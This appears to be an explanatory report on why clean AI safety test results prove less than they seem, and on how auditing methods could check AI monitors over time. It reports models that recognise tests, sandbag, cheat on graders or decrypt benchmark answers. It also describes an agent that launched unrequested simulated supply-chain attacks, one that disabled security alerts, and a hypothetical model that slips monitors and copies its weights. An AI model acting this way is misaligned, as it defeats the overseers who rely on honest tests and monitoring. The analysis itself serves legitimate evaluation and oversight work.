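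If a test uses 520 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The test is then equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If the correlation were 1, the test would be equivalent to only 52 independent prompts, and the bound would be 5.6%. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean run because the results don't vary, so they have to use an estimate from a model that sometimes failed, or assume a high value to be safe.

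Correcting for related questions can greatly widen a test's margin of error. Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, calculated this effect for three ordinary capability tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the margin was three times what it would have been for unrelated questions. The test was therefore about as precise as one with a ninth as many questions, all unrelated.

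#### Repeated samples

Running each prompt several times can catch a failure that happens on only some attempts, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to prompts the testers didn't try. Testers who run 100 prompts 20 times each and count the results as 2,000 independent trials greatly overstate how much evidence they have. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this error pseudoreplication, a term from statistics.

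*Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. Safety failures also cluster by prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), several models answered each safety prompt three times. The worst model failed in about 32% of its answers, but about two-thirds of the prompts produced no failures in three attempts, because the failures were concentrated in a small number of prompts. If the failures had been independent, only about 32% of the prompts would have produced none (0.68³).

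Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question, then calculating the margin of error across questions. Asking the same question repeatedly helps a little by making its score steadier, but it can't replace adding new questions.

Companies don't always publish enough for a reader to do this. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That suggests a failure rate per prompt of between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. Kaur reviewed nine developer reports from 2023 to 2025, and only one gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for any harm rate.

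#### Repeated grading

A clean result also proves less if the grader misses failures. In the *JailbreakBench* study, the automated grader Llama Guard caught only 39% of harmful answers. If it reported no failures in 520 answers, the upper bound on the true failure rate would be about 1.5% (0.57% divided by 0.39), rather than the 0.57% for a grader that catches every failure.

Asking the same grader again is a poor way to correct its mistakes, because it tends to repeat them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by the same language model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A second grader of a different design, or a person reading a sample of the answers marked safe, would probably add more information.

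#### Adaptive probing

Human red-teamers, and some automated ones, choose each prompt based on the model's last answer. An expert might make 100 attempts to get a model to explain a cyberattack, dropping the approaches that fail and refining the ones that nearly work. Kaur argues that these attempts make up a single trial because each depends on those before it, so it would be a mistake to put n = 100 into the formula. A second independent trial would require a different expert to start again without having seen the first one's notes.

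Counting this way leaves very few trials, but each can provide far more evidence than a prompt from a fixed list. Suppose an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Its failure then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence about a harm with a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. The rates are Kaur's illustrations and not measurements, but they show that judging an attack requires knowing how often it succeeds against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

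### Checking the test on a model that has the capability

Suppose a team spends two weeks trying to get a new model to design a working cyberattack and fails. The model may be unable to do it, or the team may not know how to bring the ability out. The team can't tell which from the result alone, however many attempts it made.

The team can learn more by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control. If the team succeeds with the reference model in nine campaigns out of ten, its failure with the new model is meaningful evidence that the new model lacks the capability. If it succeeds in only one out of ten, it would miss an unsafe model 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a failed campaign would be at least 0.9. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report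 how often their procedures succeed with them.

Even a good score on the reference model leaves a lot of uncertainty if the team ran only a few campaigns. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%, using a one-sided 95% bound. If the procedure also has a 10% chance of a false alarm on a safe model, a failed campaign against the new model would have a likelihood ratio of 0.43 at a 61% success rate, compared with 0.11 at 90%.

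The reference model also has to resemble the model being tested. A company could train an older model to carry out cyberattacks, but the new model might need different prompts or tools to show the same ability. The new model might also detect the test and underperform, which the reference model would not be expected to do. In either case, the test's success rate on the reference model would make the new model's pass look more reassuring than it is. If no earlier model has had a capability, there may be no reference model for it.

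### What a failure proves

A failure that testers can reproduce shows that the model can fail, however many other tests it passes. Testers first have to rule out a grading mistake, for example by running the prompt again and reading the answer. A pass only puts an upper limit on the model's estimated failure rate under the conditions of the test, with those prompts, tools and settings.

One failure may make little difference to the estimated failure rate. With no failures in 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.57%, and with one failure it is about 0.91%. A company could reasonably release a model after one failure if the harm were minor, such as a rude reply. If the failure were a usable recipe for a nerve agent, the low rate would be much less reassuring, since an attacker needs the answer only once. Anyone who found the prompt could also reuse or publish it, and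 the model would then fail far more often than one time in 520.

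## Why a pass may not hold after release

A test run with no failures puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate, but only for requests like those in the test, sent to the same model in the same set-up. After release, people send other kinds of requests and have far longer than the testers did to find ways to make the model fail. The model may also act differently when nothing suggests it is being tested, and the company may change the product around it. Each of these can raise the failure rate even if the testers made no mistakes.

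### Users send different requests

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two test suites of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Software scored the similarity of the prompts twice, once by shared words and once by meaning. Prompts within the suites scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but only about 0.06 against the real queries.

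This gap is unsurprising, because most people use chatbots for harmless tasks. Kaur notes that the comparison shows the suites do not represent ordinary use, but does not show how closely they resemble real attacks, which they were designed to imitate. Measuring that would require a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no public collection and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing suites.

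A test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate for a different mix of requests. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but complies with 20% of those in a language that its safety training barely covered. If one test prompt in 1,000 is in that language, the model has about a 90% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure. That result would put a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, but only for the test's mix of languages. If attackers discover the weakness and write half their harmful requests in that language, the model will comply with 10% of what they send.

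A pass may also fail to hold when users reword a request. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular phrasings from avoiding the harm however someone phrases the request, and cites published attacks that got past refusals by putting the request in the past tense. A developer can check for this by reporting how consistently the model responds to reworded versions of each request, and how much better new attacks work than known ones.

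#### One prompt at a time

Many tests grade a model's answer to a single prompt, but real users keep talking. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) is partly about this problem. People get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could be innocent, and only the whole conversation reveals that the user may be looking for vulnerable people to target.

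Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This is much stricter than grading each answer separately. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of failing, the model would fail about 10% of ten-answer conversations, so readers can't compare conversation scores with single-prompt scores without adjusting for length.

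A model may resist attacks better or worse in a conversation than on single prompts. Cisco tested 15 models with both kinds of attack, and for eight of them the success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro looked strong on single prompts but did substantially worse in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better in conversation, where 8% of attacks succeeded, the lowest rate in the group, compared with 34% on single prompts. Cisco sells AI security products and gains from alarming results, though that would not explain the models that did better in conversation.

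Another weakness of refusal rates is that a model could score very well by refusing every question about suicide. Anthropic writes that "when a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". It advises developers to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. The rate of rejecting harmless requests also matters to whether a pass will last, because if a model passed by refusing too much, customers will complain and the company may reduce the refusals that earned the pass.

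#### Testing on real traffic

The best way to make test requests representative is to use real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking conversations from the company's products, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. This covers a much wider range of tasks than a written test. But the conversations come from users of earlier models, and a model with new abilities may attract people who want something new from it.

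Real attacks are easiest to see after release. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a monitor that has Claude judge the safety of each conversation just after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because the detection rates are measured against another classifier, they don't account for misuse that both missed. They also report that since June 2026 the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Some of the harm may already have happened by the time a monitor finds misuse, but the developer can stop the misuse and add the new requests to the next test.

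### Users may get more out of the model than testers did

A model may fail at a dangerous task only because of the testers' methods. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore concludes that evaluations can set lower but not upper bounds on capability. Barnett and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

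In the original CyberSecEval 2 cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities. Another team then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The model had not changed, so the original result had greatly understated what it could do.

Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from a user's prompt. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task may look safe, but a user might get it through all of them by supplying the right worked examples. They also suggest, with much uncertainty, that later models may depend less on scaffolds because developers will train them directly to act as agents. That would make gains from scaffolds as large as GPT-4 Turbo's less common.

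Developers have admitted doubts about their own elicitation. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) says the company lacked high confidence in how well it had drawn out its models' ability to sabotage. Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic also under-elicited that model when testing whether it could time harmful actions well enough to avoid detection. He says this weakened the company's own confidence in the result, and that it had no other test to rely on.

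#### Giving testers an advantage

To assess the risk of misuse, a company needs to know what people with access to the model could get from it, not everything the model could ever do. The company can give its testers advantages that those people won't have, such as a version without safety training or with extra training on the dangerous task. If the testers still can't get a working cyberattack out of it, a beginner with an ordinary subscription probably can't either.

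Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that testers can have an advantage over attackers because they can train the model further, but they doubt that testers in 2024 met the conditions for relying on it. The advantage disappears if the company publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because an attacker can then do the same extra training. A pass that relies on this advantage therefore holds only while the company keeps the weights private. They also doubt that testers can match a hostile state, whose abilities are secret.

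The argument that testers have advantages users lack seems sound for beginners and much weaker for states. Even for beginners, it weakens with time. Users can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, rather than the weeks testers get, and anyone can publish a better scaffold in the meantime. Running the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability shows how well today's methods work, but not next year's. The company would have to repeat the elicitation as tools improve and say in its report what the testers had that users will lack. The post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

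Outside testers may also have the disadvantage of knowing less about a model than the company's staff do. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's, aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand.

None of this helps much against a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, because such a model may be better at using its abilities than people are at drawing them out. Testers can use extra training to bring out skills for which they have examples, such as exploiting known types of software flaw, but they have no examples of a type that no human has discovered.

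### The model may recognise the test, or cheat on it

A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, or hide an ability. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also says a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on, a test of dangerous capability, either because a person told it to or by its own choice.

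In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that awareness of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines newer figures from Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states during automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test appeared to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 2025 figures came from a different method, so they aren't directly comparable with these.

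cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in direction or in size. A release decision needs that estimate, because noticing every test would not be a problem if the model behaved the same anyway. The 43% does not show how often the model hid bad behaviour.

It also matters whether the model recognises single prompts or the test as a whole. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, but never on one it recognises as a test, and a safe model never fails. Before a test of 520 prompts, the company thinks its model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

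| What the unsafe model recognises | Its chance of a clean result | Chance that the model is unsafe, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Half the prompts, each independently | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| The whole test, half the time | 50.3% | 33% |

In the middle row, the company can make up for the lost evidence by doubling the number of prompts. In the last row, adding prompts would not help, because the unsafe model passes half the time however long the test is. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

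#### Which way the bias runs

Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task, and found, somewhat to its surprise, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still be used to rank models even though it did not accurately predict how often they would misbehave.

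*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment in which two Claude models faced a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice had the impression that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a company comparing Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on the traps alone would have seen a threefold improvement that was mostly absent from ordinary work.

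#### Scoring a model that cheats

Tests of ability can also give misleading results when a model recognizes that it is being tested. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking the test and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is evidence of some other skill, but not of skill at searching.

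METR ran into this difficulty when estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting a cheated run as a success raises the estimate, and counting it as a failure lowers it. Neither is clearly right, because a cheated run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

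The two higher figures are also doubtful, since METR had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even so, a company with a threshold of 40 hours would have passed the model on one figure and failed it on the other two. Developers who set a threshold beforehand need to decide at the same time how they will score cheating. Otherwise, they can choose the scoring rule after seeing which one gives a pass.

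#### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers have mostly responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a new version of its tool for automated behaviour tests, added measures to make scenarios harder to recognise as tests, and the company now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real internal work. OpenAI warns that an environment which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Replaying real conversations doesn't fully prevent recognition, because an agent's tools have to respond to whatever it does, and an error in a simulated response can reveal the test. Developers also can't easily tell whether a redesign has worked, because fewer signs of recognition could mean either that the test is more convincing or that the model's recognition has become harder to detect.

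The better remedy is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as OpenAI did with the warnings. This directly measures how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, even if nobody can detect that recognition. The comparison also has limits. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, safeguards stop some actions before anyone learns what the model would have done, and very rare failures may not appear for months. To look for these rare failures, OpenAI uses AI agents that keep changing a task to provoke misbehaviour. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data.

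Searching a model for problems can prove that one exists, but finding nothing does not prove that there are none. Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current evidence, including capability tests and auditing games, does not strongly support claims of this sort. In an auditing game, testers look for a flaw that someone has planted in a model.

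### The system changes after the test

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous cyber activity. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

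The 29.2% is evidence of what Astra tends to do without classifiers. It is not an estimate of how often the released product attacks anyone, because the product has classifiers and its users set other tasks. In the same simulation, the rate would fall to about 1.5% if the classifiers stopped 95% of such attacks, but only to 14.6% if they stopped half. Someone has to measure how well the classifiers stop this behaviour in particular, because a filter that is good at catching users who ask for an attack might miss an agent that starts one unasked.

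A pass with the safeguards on describes the product more closely than a pass without them, and it indicates how well the safeguards worked on the day of the test. But it is little help in predicting what happens if a filter breaks, if someone steals the weights, or if the company gives a trusted customer a version with looser filters. Readers also need the result without safeguards, which indicates how much depends on them.

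Safeguards can also stop working without anyone at the company deciding to change them. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied this to monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. A test done with the alerts on would not have covered the system as it operated afterward.

Cisco found that even changing configuration settings could move a model's failure rate by tens of percentage points. The clearest contrast within one model family was between the versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, the step-by-step working a model does before it answers. If a company tested one version and released the other, the pass would not apply to the released version.

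The tools a model can use also often differ between testing and release. Ryan reports that, after incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. That was a sensible precaution, but a model tested offline and released with a browser can do things that nobody tested. The remedy for all these changes is to list the version, settings, tools and safeguards that a pass covers, and to rerun the tests when any of them changes.

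#### Harm before release

Repeating the tests at release can't prevent harm that happens earlier. METR has pointed out that a model can do damage during training and internal use, so a policy of testing only before public release misses both. Barnett and Thiergart explain that this matters less for misuse by outsiders, who can't misuse a model they can't reach. If the weights are secure, a test after training comes in time. But a capable model with harmful aims could cause damage as soon as staff connect it to the company's own systems, for example by getting around security and copying itself to an unmonitored server.

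Companies have models that the public can't use. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Zvi lists several plausible reasons for holding such a model back, including that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work. If so, a test scheduled for its public release might never take place.

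Testing therefore has to start earlier and cover the work that staff give the model. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulating how a model might behave as an assistant inside an AI company. It focuses on models that quietly sabotage the safety research they are helping with, because this could make the next model less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

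## How an audit tests whether controls worked over time

To test whether a safeguard worked over time, an auditor picks occasions from the past several months when it should have run and looks for proof that it did. This evidence comes from the company's ordinary work, whereas tests of a model, even early and realistic ones, show what it did in conditions that someone arranged.

Accountants have detailed rules for auditing controls, though they did not write them for AI developers. The AICPA's attestation standards govern SOC 2 reports in the United States. ISAE 3000, an international standard, covers assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* is the fullest guide to testing a control. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, and the standard covers controls that keep errors and fraud out of financial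 reports. It doesn't bind auditors of an AI developer's safeguards, but they could follow most of its procedure.

Suppose a developer's policy requires a monitor to review every high-risk agent session within 24 hours. The monitor is a language model that reads the log of what the agent did and alerts staff to anything suspicious. Between 1 January and 30 June, the developer's agents run 20,000 high-risk sessions, and the developer hires an accounting firm to check whether the monitor reviewed them.

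### Criteria, claim and scope

The auditor first needs criteria precise enough that two competent auditors would reach much the same conclusion. "The monitor reviews every session in which an agent can run code on a live system, within 24 hours" is precise enough, while "Monitoring should be adequate" is too vague. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An AI company's own safety policy may fall short on completeness and neutrality because the company chose its contents.

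Management then makes a written claim, which accountants call an assertion. In this case, management would claim that the monitor reviewed every high-risk session from January to June as the policy requires. Managers are then answerable for the claim, and the auditor examines it. Under AS 2201, managers must also acknowledge in writing that they are responsible for the controls.

The scope determines which systems the conclusion covers. If the developer's claim covers only the agents that customers use, a favourable report is not evidence about the agents its own researchers run. A narrow scope is legitimate as long as readers can see it. The problem is more serious if a company agrees to a scope and then blocks part of the work, and the PCAOB then requires the auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

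Within the audit's scope, the auditor puts the most effort into testing controls whose failure would do the most damage, and need not test those whose failure could do only minor damage.

### Would the control work as designed?

Auditors usually test a control's design with a walkthrough, in which they follow one case from beginning to end, using the same records and systems as the staff. For the monitor, an auditor would trace one session from the agent's first action, through the log and the monitor's verdict, to the engineer who reads the alert. The auditor also asks each person involved what they are supposed to do.

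A walkthrough can uncover flaws, such as a monitor that reads only the first part of a long log, or alerts raised on a Saturday that wait until Monday. But it can't show whether the monitor would detect an agent quietly adding a weakness to software. Financial auditors can often judge a design by reading about it because they know from long experience how people falsify invoices. Nobody has comparable experience of how AI agents misbehave, so this part of the design has to be tested on examples.

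### Drawing the sample

The observation period in the example is six months. According to the PCAOB, testing over a longer period gives more evidence, and so does testing closer to the date of the conclusion. If the developer replaced its monitor in April, an auditor reporting on the whole period has to test both the old monitor and the new one.

The auditor next needs a complete list of the occasions on which the control should have run. This is probably the easiest step to get wrong. If the developer exports the list from the monitor's own records, it will omit any session the monitor missed, and every session the auditor picks will have a review attached. The list should come from another source, such as records of the computing time the agents used. The auditor also has to check a sample of the sessions labelled low-risk, because that is the only way to find any high-risk sessions that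 the software mislabelled.

The auditor draws sessions at random from the full list. If the monitor reviewed every sampled session on time, the auditor uses the formula for a clean test result to calculate the highest plausible deviation rate.

| Sessions sampled, with no deviations | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate | Unreviewed sessions this allows, out of 20,000 | Chance of missing a one-day outage | Chance of missing a six-day outage |
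|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.4% | about 1,290 | 78% | 22% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 200 | 19% | under 0.01% |

The last two columns assume that the agents ran about the same number of sessions every day. The size of the full list barely affects these figures, so a sample of 45 sessions from two million would give nearly the same bound as 45 from 20,000.

Random selection also avoids a problem with automated tests, where many prompts may be variations on one template. Sessions on the same day may well fail together, but the bound still holds if the auditor samples at random from the whole period. It would not hold for 45 sessions from three days chosen for convenience, because they would mostly be evidence about those days.

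Auditors choose a sample size by deciding what deviation rate they could tolerate. A few per cent may be fine for the approval of travel expenses, where a mistake costs little and can be corrected later. But an agent needs only one unwatched session to copy a model's weights to an outside server, so for a control like this, 300 sessions seems a better minimum than 45. The auditor may not need a sample to find unwatched sessions, because a program can match all 20,000 sessions against the monitor's records and list every gap. The auditor can then use a smaller sample to check whether the reviews were genuine.

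### Checking each session

AS 2201 ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching the work, inspecting records and performing the control again.

Asking staff whether a control worked is not enough, because the head of monitoring may sincerely but wrongly believe that the monitor never went down. Watching the monitor run on the day of a visit is weak evidence that it ran in earlier months, and people may take more care when an auditor is present, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

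To inspect the control, the auditor finds the time-stamped record of each review. To perform it again, the auditor runs the session's log through the same version of the monitor and compares the new verdict with the one on file. A mismatch might mean that someone edited the record or that the monitor had different settings at the time, although a language model can also give different verdicts on the same log. If the monitor wrongly clears a harmful session both times, the verdicts match and the auditor counts no deviation.

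### Deviations and the conclusion

If one of the 45 sessions has no review, the upper bound rises from 6.4% to 10.1%, but the reason the review is missing matters more than the new figure. An engineer may have restarted the monitor at the wrong moment, or the monitor may crash on sessions longer than four hours, which are likely to include some of the agents' most ambitious work. In the second case, a low overall failure rate would hide the monitor's complete failure on long sessions.

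Under AS 2201, a control can have deviations and still be effective. When auditors find a deviation, they reassess the risk associated with the control and how much more evidence to collect. The severity of a weakness depends on what it could let through, so it is no less severe because the unreviewed session was harmless. Another control, such as a person reading the logs of all long sessions each week, may make up for the weakness if it is precise enough.

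Auditors have to be careful about drawing more sessions after a bad result. If they examined 27 more and found no further deviations, the bound for one deviation in 72 would return to about 6.4%. But if the rule always allowed this second sample, a control with a true deviation rate of 6.4% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Auditors should set the rule before drawing the first sample, just as a model's testers should set their threshold before testing.

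The PCAOB notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

### A date or a period

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, commonly six months to a year, and lists the tests performed and any deviations found. For example, a Type 1 report dated 30 June could confirm that the invented developer had a suitable monitor in place that day, but it would take a Type 2 report covering March to show whether the monitor ran that month.

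Under AS 2201, the auditor tests controls over a period but gives an opinion as of a single date, usually the end of the financial year. An auditor who did most of the testing earlier must decide what further evidence to gather for the remaining months, considering how many there are and whether the controls have changed.

A company deciding whether to release a model faces the same gap between the period audited and the date of the decision. A Type 2 report that ends in June is evidence of how the monitor worked on the models in use that spring. If the company launches a new model in September, with longer sessions and different tools, someone has to check whether the monitor still works.

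### How much assurance

Auditors usually offer one of two levels of assurance, reasonable or limited. Under ISAE 3000, reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion, for example that the controls operated effectively. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only whether they found anything suggesting that the claim was materially wrong. The AICPA calls the corresponding engagements an examination and a review, and a SOC 2 report requires an examination.

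To give limited assurance about the monitor, an auditor might interview the staff and compare the monthly totals of sessions and reviews. These totals could match even if the monitor had reviewed some sessions twice and others never. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would be expected to do the sampling and inspection described above.

Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability. The 95% in the table applies to one sample of one control, so "reasonable assurance" doesn't mean a 95% chance that the company's safeguards work. The White House Accord doesn't specify a level.

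### Whether the control ran, and whether it helps

The sampled sessions are real work, which is a considerable advantage over an automated evaluation, since nobody has to guess whether the tasks were realistic or whether the agents behaved differently because they were being tested.

But the sample measures only coverage, the share of sessions that the monitor reviewed. To estimate how much harm the monitor catches, the company has to multiply coverage by the share of harmful sessions that the monitor recognises when it reviews them. If it recognises 39%, the share of harmful answers that Llama Guard caught in the *JailbreakBench* study, it catches only 39% of harmful sessions even when it reviews every session. A monitor that recognises 90% would catch about 84% with coverage of 93.6%, the lowest coverage that is plausible when a sample of 45 sessions shows no deviations. Yet an auditor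 might find several deviations for this second monitor and would find none for the first, because the first reviewed every session.

The recognition rate has to come from an experiment, such as planting harmful sessions among ordinary ones and counting the alerts. This is an automated evaluation of the monitor, and an auditor can complement it by checking that the company ran the experiment every month and acted on the results.

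### Which AI controls suit this kind of test

A control is easy to audit if it should run on identifiable occasions and leaves a record each time.

| Control | List to check or sample from | Evidence | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release sign-off | Every launch and update, including internal ones | Approval dated before launch, with test results for the version launched | Staff launched on Monday and signed on Wednesday |
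| Monitoring coverage | Agent sessions, taken from computing records | A time-stamped review of each session | A session with no review |
| Access to model weights | Every account that can reach the weights | Approval by the responsible manager, and removal when people leave | A former employee's account still works |
| Incident escalation | Every alert above a set severity | The times at which each person received it | The safety team heard a week late |

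Some of these events are rare. A developer might make only four major releases in six months, and the auditor can check them all and state exactly how many had a proper sign-off. Even if all four did, that is a poor basis for predicting future releases. Treated as a sample of how the company behaves, four out of four gives an upper bound of 53% on the rate of missed sign-offs.

Other safeguards leave plenty of paperwork, but there are no accepted criteria for judging whether they are good enough:

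- whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities
- whether the reasoning in a safety case is sound
- whether a monitor would catch a model that was trying to evade it
- whether training has made a model's aims safe
- whether the risk that remains after all the safeguards is acceptable

An auditor can confirm that a safety case exists and that the right executive signed it before launch. Experts have to judge whether its argument is convincing, and they may disagree. Auditing guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, include checks that the required work was done and documented. Under these guidelines, auditors of AI applications look for records of red-teaming by independent specialists and confirm that independent audits take place at least every 12 months. A company could pass both checks even if its red-teaming was too weak to find anything.

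A report on AI from the accounting profession urged accountants to help develop the criteria for AI assurance, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. Until such criteria exist, auditors will be tempted to report on whether the company followed its own process, because they can check that.

### Four levels of AI assurance

In January 2026, *Frontier AI auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) designed for frontier AI companies. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much they have to take on trust. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which would gain business if the idea spread.

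| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor sends prompts to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and sees a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and differences between documents and practice |
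| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
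| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several separate teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

AAL-1 is mostly a test of one model, with some questions about the company. Brundage and his co-authors concede that it would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They call it the peak of current practice in AI and recommend it as a minimum for frontier developers.

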